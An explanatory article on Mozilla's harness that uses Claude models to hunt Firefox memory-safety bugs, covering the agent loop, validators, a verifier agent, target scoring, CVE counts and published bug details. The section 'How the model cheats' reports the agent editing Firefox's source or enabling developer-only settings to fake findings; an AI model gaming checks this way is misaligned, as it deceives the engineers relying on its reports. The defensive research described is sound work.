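The prompt tells the model that the code contains a bug, though nobody knows beforehand whether it does. ChatPRD's *Build an AI Agentic Harness for Automated Security Bug Hunting*, a guide based on a demonstration by Brian Grinstead, calls this claim a "creative lie" that keeps the model searching. If the model were only asked whether the code was safe, it might take a quick look and answer that it was. In a chatbot, the same claim would produce false bug reports, because a model can nearly always describe a plausible bug when told there is one. In Mozilla's harness, an imaginary bug fails its test and wastes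 only computer time.

The model works in a full copy of Firefox's source code. It has a terminal, where it can read and write files, and commands for building and running the browser. Mozilla has published a set of such tools, described on a site that distributes Python software, in PyPI's *Firefox security audit MCP tools*. The main ones are:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| browser_evaluator | Opens a test case in an AddressSanitizer build of Firefox and reports any crash |
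| js_shell_evaluator | Runs a script in the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser |
| nss_gtest_evaluator | Runs a test of NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library |
| build_firefox, build_nss | Compile Firefox or NSS from source |
| search_bugs, get_bugs | Look up existing reports in Bugzilla |

### The search loop

A model that chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools is known as an agent. Mozilla runs its main agent with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's software library for building them, according to Vo (2026), in *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos*. In outline, a search goes like this:

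```
choose a target file
tell the model: there is a bug here; find it and build a test case

repeat:
    the model reads the code and picks a possible bug
    the model writes a test case meant to trigger it
    the harness runs the test case in an AddressSanitizer build
    if there is a crash that is not on the ignore list:
        save the test case and the model's explanation
        stop
    if the run has reached its limit:
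        stop without a finding
    give the model the output, so that it can try again
```

Suppose the target file handles one kind of HTML element. The model looks for a risky operation in the file, such as one that keeps using an object after other code might have released it. It then works out how a web page could reach that operation and writes the page. If Firefox does not crash, an earlier check may have rejected the page's input, so the model revises the page to get past that check.

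Finding a bug can take many attempts. Grinstead showed Vo a search involving the legend element, which captions a group of form fields. The agent's first thirteen attempts failed and the fourteenth crashed the browser. Grinstead told Help Net Security that when AddressSanitizer reports nothing, "you tell the agent to keep working until it does". A search still needs some limit, because the file may contain no bug that the model can trigger.

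Mozilla engineers compared this kind of search with fuzzing in the Hacker News discussion *Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. IainIreland, who works on the JavaScript engine, thought that fuzzers explore far more program states but that a model is better at picking promising ones. A model starts from the code, so it can look for ways to make one of the programmer's assumptions false. IainIreland was most impressed by bugs where the engine checks something and acts on it later, and the test case invalidates the check in between.

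Another engineer, mccr8, gave the example of code behind a checksum, which usually stops a fuzzer. A model can find the suspicious code, calculate the right checksum and include it in the test case.

### What counts as proof

The validator is the part of the harness that decides whether a test case has succeeded. For most memory bugs, it only needs to check for a report from AddressSanitizer. The published tool for the JavaScript engine also accepts crashes in which the operating system kills the program, and reports from a similar checker for undefined behaviour (operations whose result the C++ language leaves open). It ignores ordinary JavaScript errors, so a typing mistake in a script does not count as a success. The browser tool ignores a list of known crashes and hangs, such as common ones during Firefox's shutdown.

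The JavaScript engine also contains many assertions, which stop a test version of the program when they fail. According to sfink, another engineer on the engine, these failures are the main sign of a defect there, and the team nearly always treats them as serious. The models still try to build a proof that an attacker could use the flaw.

When a search succeeds, the harness saves the test case along with the model's explanation of the bug and its severity. Developers have found the test case more dependable than the explanation. In sfink's experience, the model's analysis is "usually subtly wrong in important ways", so developers still have to work out the cause themselves. Without a test case, they sometimes get only a list of the functions that were running when Firefox crashed, or a vague warning from a program that analyses source code, as mccr8 explained in HieronymusBosch's discussion.

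### How the model cheats

An agent told to cause a crash may do so in a way that no attacker could. Vo reports that Mozilla's agent sometimes edited Firefox's source code to create the vulnerability it then claimed to have found, or switched on settings that only developers use. AddressSanitizer cannot detect this kind of cheating, because the memory error it reports is real.

Mozilla therefore has a second agent, the verifier, examine each successful test case before engineers see it. The verifier looks for altered code, unrealistic settings and assumptions that would not hold in an ordinary copy of Firefox. It is also a language model and can make mistakes, but its task is to find fault with the test case, so accepting a crash that doesn't demonstrate a real flaw would not help it succeed. When one of the few false positives reached the engineers, Mozilla changed the harness to prevent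 similar ones.

Many more suspected bugs never got that far. In HieronymusBosch's discussion, sfink vaguely remembered an early count of the Claude models' raw findings "in the mid-thousands" and described the 271 as a small, validated subset. If the count was about 5,000, about one in twenty ended up among the 271. The rest were not necessarily all false positives, because some may have been duplicates or real bugs that Mozilla fixed in other releases. If engineers had spent two hours checking each of 5,000 reports without the tests, they would have needed 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time.

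### The rule for sandbox escapes

A sandbox escape starts from a content process that an attacker already controls. To demonstrate the whole attack, the model would first need a separate exploit to take over the content process. Building that exploit would take a lot of effort and reveal nothing about the parent process, the part Mozilla wants to test.

Mozilla therefore lets the model alter Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code runs only in the content process. This simulates an attacker who has taken over the content process and can use it to send messages to the parent process. Mozilla's bounty programme has similar rules for human researchers.

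The Prompt:Open flaw of 2019 shows how this would work. The model could change the content process to send a forged Prompt:Open message, then see what the unaltered parent does with it. It would not be allowed to remove a check from the parent, because it would then have created the flaw itself. Since some changes are allowed, the verifier cannot reject every test case with altered code. It has to work out where the altered code runs, because the two processes share a lot of source code and a change meant for one can easily affect the other.

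Letting a model weaken a browser's code could be risky if the changes got out. Grinstead told Help Net Security that the model works on a local copy of the source code, on an isolated machine, and has no way to publish its changes. The altered code appears only in the bug report.

### From one terminal to many machines

At first, while Opus 4.6 looked for sandbox escapes, engineers watched each run live in a terminal and adjusted the prompts and the harness as they went. A basic harness needs little software. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox* describes one that consists of a single prompt passed from the command line to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

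Once the supervised runs worked well, Mozilla began running many searches at the same time. Each search has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that receives a copy of Firefox and one target file. The agent looks for bugs in that file, and the harness writes any findings to shared storage. Mozilla then destroys the machine.

The searches do not need to communicate with one another, so Mozilla can cover more code by starting more machines, and a test that damages one machine cannot disrupt the other searches. The agent can still read the rest of the source code. It often needs to, because a bug in the target file may depend on what happens in a distant part of the browser.

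Independent searches can find the same bug. In a use-after-free, for instance, code in one file may free memory that code in another file later uses. A search starting from either file could end with the same crash.

### Choosing where to look

Firefox has tens of thousands of files and tens of millions of lines of code, and Grinstead told Vo that an agent does not give useful results when it targets the whole browser. Mozilla chooses targets using both automated signals and human judgement, which led it to begin with sandbox escapes.

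For the automated part, Mozilla first has a language model score the files, which is much cheaper than searching them. The prompt describes the kinds of file the model will see, including C++ code, IPDL files (which define the messages that Firefox's processes send one another), and WebIDL files (which define the functions that web pages can call). It also includes Mozilla's guidance on how to classify security bugs. The model then gives each file one score for how likely it is to contain a memory-safety problem and another for how easily a web page could reach its code.

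A file called document.cpp ranks near the top because it is large and complicated and web pages can reach it directly. An equally complicated file that no page can reach would get a lower second score. The scores are rough guesses, but a bad guess does limited harm. Mozilla wastes some computer time on a file that scores too high, and may take longer to find the bugs in one that scores too low.

Mozilla then considers how thoroughly the agent has explored a file and whether recent runs on it found only bugs Mozilla already knew about. Without this information, the system would keep returning to the same large files. In May, Mozilla was searching particular files and functions this way and also planned to scan new code changes.

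### From a finding to a bug report

Mozilla uses the rest of the pipeline to turn the harness's findings into fixed bugs. Software first compares each new finding with known issues, as it does for fuzzing, but this can miss duplicates because the same mistake can cause crashes that look different. Mozilla's published Bugzilla tools can fetch the comments and attachments of old reports as well as their titles, so an agent can also compare the causes.

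Engineers then track each new bug in Bugzilla and triage it, deciding how serious it is and who should deal with it. IainIreland said they look at a bug just long enough to choose a severity rating, and "if there's any real question, we assume the worst and move on". A longer investigation might show that some of the bugs are harmless, but fixing a bug is usually less work than investigating it. Another agent proposes a fix for each confirmed bug, though engineers review every fix and often write their own.

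The Firefox engineers who received the bug reports also helped improve the pipeline. Mozilla says they worked closely with the people building it, who had to revise it many times. For example, if engineers keep receiving reports that depend on a private function no website can call, the builders can tell the verifier to reject such reports.

Mozilla thinks that other projects may be able to reuse a harness but not the pipeline around it. The loop of reading code, writing a test and running it is much the same for any program. A team that works on a video player could replace the command that builds Firefox with its own and have the agent write video files instead of web pages. But the pipeline depends on how a project tracks its bugs, which ones it considers dangerous, who is responsible for each part of the code and how it releases updates. A project with three maintainers and no formal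 severity ratings would have little use for Mozilla's version.

Even the harness may be hard to transfer to a project that has no clear test of success. Mozilla had spent years on fuzzing, AddressSanitizer builds and automated testing before it gave these tools to a model. Vo points out that most teams have neither this infrastructure nor so clear a signal of success.

### Changing the model

Mozilla found it trivial to swap models once the whole pipeline was in place. A new model receives the same instruction and tools, and its test cases have to pass the same checks. When Mozilla got access to Claude Mythos Preview, it could use the model in a system it had already tested with Opus 4.6.

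The published tools use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software, so they are not tied to one company's agents. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) warns that developers who built tightly around a single model have already seen it become unavailable or fall behind a better one.

In Mozilla's experience, a better model improves three parts of the work: spotting possible bugs, building test cases that demonstrate them, and explaining their causes and effects. The improvements in spotting and testing multiply. Suppose one model picks a real bug in 20% of its searches and builds a working test case for half of those, so that 10% of its searches succeed. If a new model raises these figures to 30% and 75%, about 22% of its searches will succeed. The success rate more than doubles, although each skill improves by only half.

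IainIreland suspected that Mythos differed from Opus in this way. After fixing one bug, the engineer asked Opus to look for similar ones. Opus reported a possible bug, but when asked for a test case, it stopped after 20 minutes without producing one. A model can hold only a limited amount of text in a single session, so one that identified sooner why the idea was wrong would have had more room left to find a real bug. However, IainIreland had never used Mythos directly and was judging it only by the bugs it found. Grinstead divides the credit for the results about equally between the model and the harness.

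### What a crash test misses

In HieronymusBosch's discussion, mccr8 wrote that the harness is "only as good as your validator". Memory errors that AddressSanitizer reports are the easiest flaws to validate. Logic flaws are much harder because they usually don't cause a crash. Even if the agent triggers a serious one, the harness will report that nothing happened, and the agent will probably move on to another idea.

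According to mozdeco, a Mozilla engineer in the discussion, the pipeline looks only for crashes, and almost all the bugs Mythos found showed signs of memory corruption. The exceptions were a handful of bugs in the JavaScript code that Firefox's processes use to communicate. People also found a smaller number of bugs by reading code. Some of those had no test case, but mozdeco estimated that well over 90% of all the bugs had one.

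Assertions help somewhat, because they can make a logic error cause a crash if a programmer thought to check for it. But they help little in parts of Firefox that have few of them, and a programmer who overlooked a possible attack is unlikely to have written an assertion against it.

The choice of targets adds to the bias, since one of the two scores is about memory safety. That choice may also explain why a commenter, tialaramex, found that every published bug report they examined involved C++ code. Firefox's Rust code probably has few memory bugs anyway, but Vo's description of the scoring prompt does not mention Rust files, and Mozilla's system may hardly have searched them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many flaws the Rust code contains.

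The harness can also fail to report risky code that is not yet exploitable. sfink maintains a program that searches Firefox's source code for one risky pattern, in which code keeps using an object's old address after Firefox may have moved or deleted the object to free up memory. The program had skipped one variety of this pattern because sfink thought it unlikely to cause real bugs. After Claude began reporting vulnerabilities of that variety, sfink extended the program to cover it. By the time the program had scanned all of Firefox, Claude had found every important problem on its list. The program also listed several places Claude had not reported. sfink did not know whether anyone could trigger a bug there, but a later change to Firefox might make one of them dangerous.

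To catch more logic flaws, mccr8 suggested adding a JavaScript function to the test version of Firefox. The function would crash the browser only if it ran in the parent process. The agent would try to get the parent to run a script that calls this function, and the validator would look for that crash. The crash would prove that the agent could run its own JavaScript with the parent's powers, even without a memory error. This test would have suited the Prompt:Open flaw, which let an attacker open web content in the parent.

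The function would detect only one kind of damage. A flaw that let one website read another's data, or let a content process obtain a file without running script in the parent, would need a different test. Each new test could also give the agent new ways to cheat. Anthropic had to keep tightening the checker in its exploit experiment for this reason. The function would "maybe" turn up subtler bugs, according to mccr8.

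## April 2026: the announcement and what the number 271 counts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla had tried an early version, and two weeks after the announcement it was among the first users to publish a result, as heise's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI* noted.

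### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not train it specifically to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute its skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, which help a model repair software as well as attack it.

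To compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, they repeated the Firefox exploit test, in which Opus had succeeded twice in about 350 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, an intermediate step towards an exploit. The 181 are successful attempts, not different bugs, and the target was again the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser.

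In another test, the researchers ran several models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model caused on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest level was 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it to find a way into a program and had a working exploit the next morning.

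Anthropic restricted the model largely because of these exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model's ability to combine several partial exploits into a complete attack worried them most.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Mozilla was not one of the eleven, and Holley described its access as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic.

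According to heise, some people debated whether the restriction reflected honest concern, clever publicity or a shortage of computing capacity. Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic reported, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. For some of these, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that would let them prove later that they already had the details. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

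By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme for security professionals, with access to newer models.

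### Holley's post of 21 April

Holley published the post on the day Mozilla released Firefox 150 and attributed the 271 findings to an "initial evaluation" of the model. The post did not list the bugs or describe their severity, the search method or the cost.

Holley judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, whose work Mozilla had studied for years. His team had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and the model could not, and had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. He argued from this that defenders could finally win.

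Mozilla's evidence doesn't fully support the first claim. Its pipeline looked for crashes, so it hardly tested whether the model could match people at finding logic flaws that don't cause crashes.

Holley's remark that one such bug would have been a red alert in 2025 is also hard to take literally, because Mozilla fixed more than 250 security bugs that year, dozens of them rated high or critical. He may have been thinking of how the industry reacts when someone reveals a serious browser flaw, since routine fixes rarely get much attention.

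The post mentioned the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, and Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) compared the 271 with that figure. Both numbers count only bugs with a security rating, so 271 should be compared with 22 rather than with all 112 of Anthropic's reports. But the twelvefold difference does not measure how much better the new model was. Anthropic's researchers found the 22 in about two weeks, working from outside Mozilla, while Mozilla's engineers found the 271 with a system built for Firefox. The 22 also exclude the bugs that Mozilla itself had found with Opus 4.6.

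Mozilla's advisory describes the bugs as present in Firefox 149, which people were already using. Ars Technica reported that the model had analysed unreleased source code, which could wrongly suggest that Mythos caught the bugs before they reached users.

### Three CVEs credited to Claude

Readers who wanted to check the figure of 271 turned to the security advisory that Mozilla (2026) published with Firefox 150. They found about 40 CVEs. Only three mentioned Claude:

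| CVE | Flaw | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6746 | Use-after-free in the code for page structure and HTML | High |
| CVE-2026-6757 | Invalid pointer in WebAssembly | Moderate |
| CVE-2026-6758 | Use-after-free in WebAssembly | Moderate |

Even these three were not part of the 271. They came from the Frontier Red Team's earlier reports, and Mozilla gave each its own CVE, as it normally does for bugs reported by outsiders. The advisory did not mention Mythos.

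Mozilla explained on 7 May that CVEs covered all 271 flaws and that about two thirds were rated high severity. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had reasonably but mistakenly suggested that many were probably less severe or did not meet the threshold for a public CVE.

### How one CVE can cover a hundred bugs

At the time, Mozilla grouped its own staff's findings under shared CVEs, which it calls rollups. Firefox 150 had three, with almost identical descriptions. In each, Mozilla refers to "memory safety bugs" and presumes that, with enough effort, attackers could have exploited some of them to run their own code.

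Mozilla sorted the bugs into these three groups by the versions of Firefox they affected. CVE-2026-6784 covers bugs that were in Firefox 149 but not in the extended support releases, which are older versions that Mozilla keeps secure for organisations that want less frequent software changes. CVE-2026-6786 covers bugs that were also in extended support release 140, and CVE-2026-6785 covers those that were in release 115 as well. This grouping helps administrators decide which computers need the update, but it doesn't show how Mozilla found each bug. The advisory lists individual employees, including Grinstead, and Mozilla's fuzzing team as the reporters.

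Mozilla gave the number of bugs in each group in its May account:

154 + 55 + 107 = 316

Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 316 bugs linked in the three entries. Mozilla had found the other 45 by fuzzing, reading code, or running other models in the same pipeline. An outsider could have counted all 316 by following the links, but could not have told which 45 Mythos Preview had not found, because Mozilla keeps such bug reports private for months.

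Cybersecurity Help's *Buffer overflow in Mozilla Firefox and Firefox for Android* (2026) links to the Bugzilla entries behind CVE-2026-6784. Bugzilla numbers its entries in order. Five of the linked entries have numbers below 2,000,000, while the twelve AI-assisted reports that Mozilla later opened all have numbers above 2,021,000. The five are probably older reports that had been waiting for a fix, which would put them among the 45.

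The same list has 55 entries, although Mozilla gave the figure as 154 for CVE-2026-6784 and 55 for CVE-2026-6785. Mozilla probably swapped the two, which doesn't affect the total but does affect how old the bugs appear to be. If CVE-2026-6785 is the larger group, 154 of the 316 bugs were also in extended support release 115, which dates from July 2023. Nearly half of the bugs would then be almost three years old or older.

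Grouping makes CVE counts a poor measure of what AI has found. Anthropic's 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 received 22 CVEs because they came from outside Mozilla, while the 271 shared three CVEs with 45 other bugs because Mozilla's own staff ran the search. If Anthropic had run the same search and reported the results, the advisory might have had hundreds of entries. Mozilla points out that some browser makers assign no CVEs to bugs they find themselves, so comparing browsers by their CVE counts can also mislead.

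### The 423 fixes of April

Firefox 150 was only one of the versions Mozilla released in April. Across all of them it fixed 423 security bugs. It gave exact figures for the 271 and for outside reports, and divided the remaining 111 into rough thirds:

| How the bug was found | Fixes released in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
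| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Based on these figures, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs, or 73%. The whole pipeline, including the other models, found about 82%. The figure of 271 therefore understates what Mozilla had found with Mythos by the end of April. Mozilla fixed more of Mythos's findings in Firefox 150.0.2, released on 7 May, too late for the April count (Mozilla, 2026).

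Mozilla published a chart of its monthly fixes from all sources and at all severities. Fixes in 2025 ranged from 17 to 31 a month, averaging 21.5 and totaling 258. In 2026 there were 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. April's total slightly exceeded the 420 from the previous fifteen months combined. The headline of heise's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April* wrongly extended the comparison to two years.

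Mozilla's pipeline does not account for the whole increase. Without the pipeline, Mozilla would still have fixed about 78 bugs in April, more than three times the 2025 average. The 41 outside reports alone were almost twice that average. Three CVEs are credited to Claude, which shows that some of the outside reporters also had AI help. The 78 is therefore not an estimate of how many bugs Mozilla would have fixed without any AI.

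The chart also makes the change look more sudden than it was. It counts bugs in the month when Mozilla released the fixes, not when it found the flaws, and Firefox 150 delivered the results of a longer search all at once. Most of that search covered code built up over many years, so April's figure mainly measures how many old bugs the new method could find. It is weak evidence of how quickly Firefox's developers were adding new ones.

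### The severity ratings

Mozilla rates each security bug by the harm it could do and by how much an attacker would need from the victim. The definitions below come from Mozilla's May account and its staff guide, *Severity Ratings*.

| Rating | Among the 271 | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| sec-critical | 0 | Technically the same as sec-high, but an immediate danger to users | A flaw that attackers are already using |
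| sec-high | 180 | An attacker could exploit the bug while the victim browses normally | Most memory corruption; sandbox escapes; theft of any file |
| sec-moderate | 80 | The victim would have to do something unusual, or the damage is more limited | A leak of the user's name on the computer |
| sec-low | 11 | A real security flaw, but usually unexploitable or very limited | A page that fills the screen without the user's permission |

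The absence of sec-critical bugs is only limited reassurance. Mozilla's staff had once used the top two ratings inconsistently, and Mozilla later told developers that both would cover the same types of bug, with sec-critical marking urgency. A very easily exploited bug could be rated sec-critical even if it was neither public nor being exploited. Other flaws that Mozilla finds itself and keeps secret will rarely qualify, however dangerous they might be in an attacker's hands.

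Two thirds of the 271 bugs were sec-high, almost the same proportion as among the 22 bugs from Opus 4.6 (14 of 22). Mythos Preview found far more bugs, but these figures give no sign that they were more severe on average. The two searches covered different parts of Firefox, which limits the comparison.

A bug rated sec-moderate can also be a serious memory error. Mozilla normally gives this rating to errors that occur only when the computer runs out of memory, unless someone can show exactly how to cause them. The rating also applies to a crash that depends on unreliable timing, if the attacker cannot try again, and to any bug that works only if the victim has opened Firefox's developer tools. Mozilla still fixes moderate and low bugs, partly because an attacker may be able to combine one with another flaw.

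In its May account, Mozilla gave "a safe crash" as an example of a sec-low bug, the lowest rating, but under its staff guide a safe crash of a content process is not a security problem. Only 11 of the 271 bugs were sec-low, so applying the stricter definition would lower the total by at most 11.

### Why a sec-high bug needs no exploit

An AddressSanitizer report of a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access is normally enough for Mozilla to rate a bug sec-high. Mozilla did not build an exploit for each of the 180 bugs it gave that rating.

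This rule will overrate some bugs. In FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that let an attacker write a few bytes past the end of a block of memory. AddressSanitizer can confirm such an error, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit and did not consider it critical. A similar bug in Firefox would probably be rated sec-high. The 180 bugs are therefore of a dangerous kind, but an unknown number of them may be useless to an attacker. People came to disagree about whether all 271 should be called vulnerabilities.

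Testing whether each bug can be exploited would be expensive, since Anthropic had earlier estimated that writing an exploit costs about ten times as much as finding the bug. A failed attempt would also be weak evidence that the bug is safe, because another attacker might succeed. Mozilla would rather not risk dismissing a bug that turns out to be exploitable.

The repeated exploit test gives some support to this policy. Most of the bugs in Firefox 147 would have seemed nearly harmless if judged by what Opus 4.6 could do with them. Within about a month of publishing that result, Anthropic reported 181 successful exploits by a newer model.

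## What the published bugs were

Mozilla normally keeps the details of a security bug private for several months after it ships a fix, because some people are slow to update. In May 2026, it made an exception and made twelve of its bug reports public. It cited the extraordinary interest in its results and the urgency for other software projects, and it hoped the reports would make its assessment of the models more credible.

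Outsiders could now check these twelve findings against Firefox's source code, but the twelve may not be typical. Mozilla tried to choose bugs from different parts of the browser, called the selection "somewhat arbitrary", and had an obvious reason to include impressive bugs. At least one of the twelve, bug 2022034, is not among the 271 announced for Firefox 150, because Mozilla had already fixed it in Firefox 149.

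| Bug | Part of Firefox | What went wrong | Process at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026305 | HTML tables | A row count outgrew its 16 bits | Content |
| 2024918 | WebAssembly compiler | The compiler left memory unfilled | Content |
| 2025977 | XSLT | Firefox freed a lookup table in use | Content |
| 2024653 | object element | Firefox freed an element in use | Content |
| 2024437 | legend element | Firefox freed an object too early | Content |
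| 2027298 | Colour picker | Firefox freed a callback in use | Content |
| 2022034 | Messages between processes | The parent took a number for an address | Parent |
| 2021894 | IndexedDB | A race upset a reference count | Parent |
| 2022733 | WebTransport | A race occurred while copying a list | Parent |
| 2023817 | Desktop wallpaper | The parent decoded an untrusted image | Parent |
| 2029813 | RLBox | A check on library results had a gap | Content |
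| 2023958 | DNS | Firefox read past the end of a buffer | Parent |

### A table with too many rows

A cell in an HTML table can span several rows, and the rowspan attribute sets how many. Firefox once stored this number in 13 bits and capped it at 8,190. In 2011 a software maker complained that a table of 15,000 rows went wrong after row 8,190. According to Mozilla's *rowspan values are capped at 8190*, a developer then gave rowspan three bits from the neighbouring field for column spans, which never exceeded 1,000. The new rowspan field could hold values up to 65,535, and Firefox capped rowspan at 65,534.

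That cap applied only to the number written in the page. HTML also allows a rowspan of zero, which makes the cell continue to the end of its group of rows. Firefox calculated this span from the rows in the table, and the cap did not limit the result. Once a page had added more than 65,535 rows, the span no longer fitted in its 16-bit field. The field keeps only the lowest 16 bits of a larger number, so a span of 65,540 would become 4.

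Code that relies on the stored number can then use the wrong amount of memory. To fix this kind of flaw, developers have to limit both the span the page supplies and the span Firefox calculates.

Fuzzers missed the bug for years, although the test case is extremely small. If a fuzzer builds a table one row at a time, with a 99% chance of adding another row at each step, its chance of reaching 65,536 rows is about 1 in 10^286. A script can add that many rows with a short loop, but fuzzers usually prioritise inputs that run quickly. The table would also need a cell with a rowspan of zero. A model can read the code to find the number of rows it has to exceed.

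### One wrong comparison in the compiler

WebAssembly programs can create small records called structs. If a function uses a struct only for its own calculations, Firefox's optimising compiler can make the code faster by keeping the struct's values in the processor's registers instead of creating the struct. This is safe only if the struct never "escapes" from the function. A struct escapes if, for example, the program stores it inside another struct that other code can reach.

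The compiler looks for escapes by following every use of the struct, which can acquire a new name. At the top of a loop, for instance, a value may come either from before the loop or from the previous round, so the compiler gives the combined value its own name. When the compiler reached an instruction that stored something in another struct, it compared the stored value with the original name instead of the name it was following at that point. If the program stored the struct under its new name, the two did not match, and the compiler wrongly concluded that the struct had not escaped.

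The compiler then removed the instruction that filled in the struct. The program still created the struct and stored it where other code could find it, but its field contained whatever had been in that memory before. Firefox would treat that leftover data as the address of an object. An attacker who had prepared the memory could make Firefox accept a fake object and might then take over the content process, according to Mozilla's *Escape analysis bypass via phi*.

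The fix changed one line so that the compiler compares the stored value with the current name. Mozilla traced the mistake to a revision of the struct code in Firefox 137. The old version had checked whether the value was in position 3 of the instruction, and an engineer tidying up the code replaced the unexplained 3 with a comparison that was easier to read but wrong. That engineer confirmed that the AI's "analysis and suggested fix are correct", and a colleague agreed. Firefox developers have often found the models' explanations less reliable than this.

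Mozilla and outside researchers had both fuzzed this code extensively. A fuzzer that triggered the bug would have detected it, because an assertion fails in test versions of Firefox and the program gives a different result with the optimisation switched off. The hard part was generating a program that triggered it. The program needed three kinds of struct stored inside one another, and a loop that ran often enough for the compiler to optimise it. The new name appeared only after the compiler had optimised away one of the other structs.

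A researcher had previously found and reported a flaw in this area by auditing the code. The flaw, CVE-2024-8385, was an error in how Firefox compared struct types. Mozilla dated it to Firefox 108.

### Objects that disappear while in use

Four of the bugs are use-after-frees that follow the same pattern. While a Firefox function is working on an object, it allows other code to run, and that code causes Firefox to free the object.

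The oldest of the four bugs had been in Firefox for about 20 years. It was in the code for XSLT, a language for turning XML documents into other forms, such as web pages. XSLT's key() function finds parts of a document by value, much as a reader looks up a word in an index. Firefox stores the data for these lookups in a hash table, a block of memory divided into slots. When the table gets too full, Firefox moves everything to a larger block and frees the old one.

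The bug occurred when one key() call started before another had finished. The outer call held the address of a slot in the table. If the inner call added enough entries to fill the table, Firefox moved the entries and freed the old block. The outer call then kept using the old address in the freed block.

A standard fix is to look up the entry again after any step that might have changed the table. Mozilla's engineers had earlier proposed this for CVE-2026-24869, a bug with the same mechanism in Firefox's page layout code. They had known about the danger when they reviewed that code, but one of them wrote in Mozilla's bug tracker that "this escaped us at the time" and guessed that the code's structure had hidden the problem.

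Fuzzers may have missed the XSLT bug early on because of a different crash in key(). In 2009 a tester found that key() could crash Firefox by running out of space for nested function calls. The crash happened so quickly that the tester had to stop fuzzing key(), according to Mozilla's bug tracker. Mozilla fixed that crash only in Firefox 43, about six years later. Fuzzers then had another ten years to find the XSLT bug, so the earlier crash explains at most part of the delay. To trigger the XSLT bug, fuzzers also needed one call to interrupt another when the table was nearly full.

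Skilled people had searched the XSLT code as well. Fratric, the Project Zero researcher who had fuzzed the major browsers in 2017, reported a use-after-free there that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 135. Fratric also found that a function for sorting XSLT results could give inconsistent answers, which could lead Firefox to read outside a list (CVE-2025-1932). Before Mozilla had released a fix for another XSLT use-after-free, CVE-2022-26485, it received evidence that attackers were exploiting it.

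The second bug involved the object element, which embeds other content in a page. Firefox normally holds back the page's scripts while it changes an element's attributes, but it did not do so when a script set an attribute to the value it already had. Setting the same value could still make Firefox reload other content nested inside the element. Reloading closed the nested document, which ran a script the page had supplied. That script could delete the nested element while Firefox was still working on it, and Firefox then wrote to the freed memory.

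Mozilla's repair also holds back scripts when the value is unchanged. Before reloading nested elements, Firefox now makes a list that keeps them all in memory until it has finished. It also detaches the nested document from its element before closing the document, so it no longer has to write to the element afterwards.

The test case for this bug used a function that exists only in fuzzing versions of Firefox, but the function only made Firefox free the memory at a predictable moment. According to Mozilla's *Heap use-after-free*, an ordinary page could reach the dangerous state, in which Firefox was still using an element that nothing kept in memory. The flaw was therefore real. Its usefulness to an attacker was less certain, because the report suggested printing or certain network requests as other ways to make Firefox free the memory but did not demonstrate them.

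A fuzzer can easily set an attribute to its existing value, but it is unlikely to do so on an element containing a document whose script deletes that element when the document closes. The 15-year-old legend bug needed even more coordination. Its test case combined the limit on how deeply function calls can nest, properties that scripts add to page elements, and cycle collection, in which Firefox frees groups of objects that refer only to one another. These features belong to distant parts of the browser, and a fuzzer may exercise all of them without ever combining them in the right order.

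The colour picker bug required a user to choose a colour. A script cannot do this on the user's behalf, so a fuzzer running unattended never gets past that step. The model altered Firefox to simulate the choice. The page's response then let other events run, which closed the picker and freed the callback, the code that was still handling the choice.

### Checking first and acting later

In a related kind of mistake, called a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, a program checks that something is true, but it is no longer true when the program acts on it. In the XSLT bug, for instance, the slot's address was correct when Firefox looked it up but no longer correct when Firefox used it.

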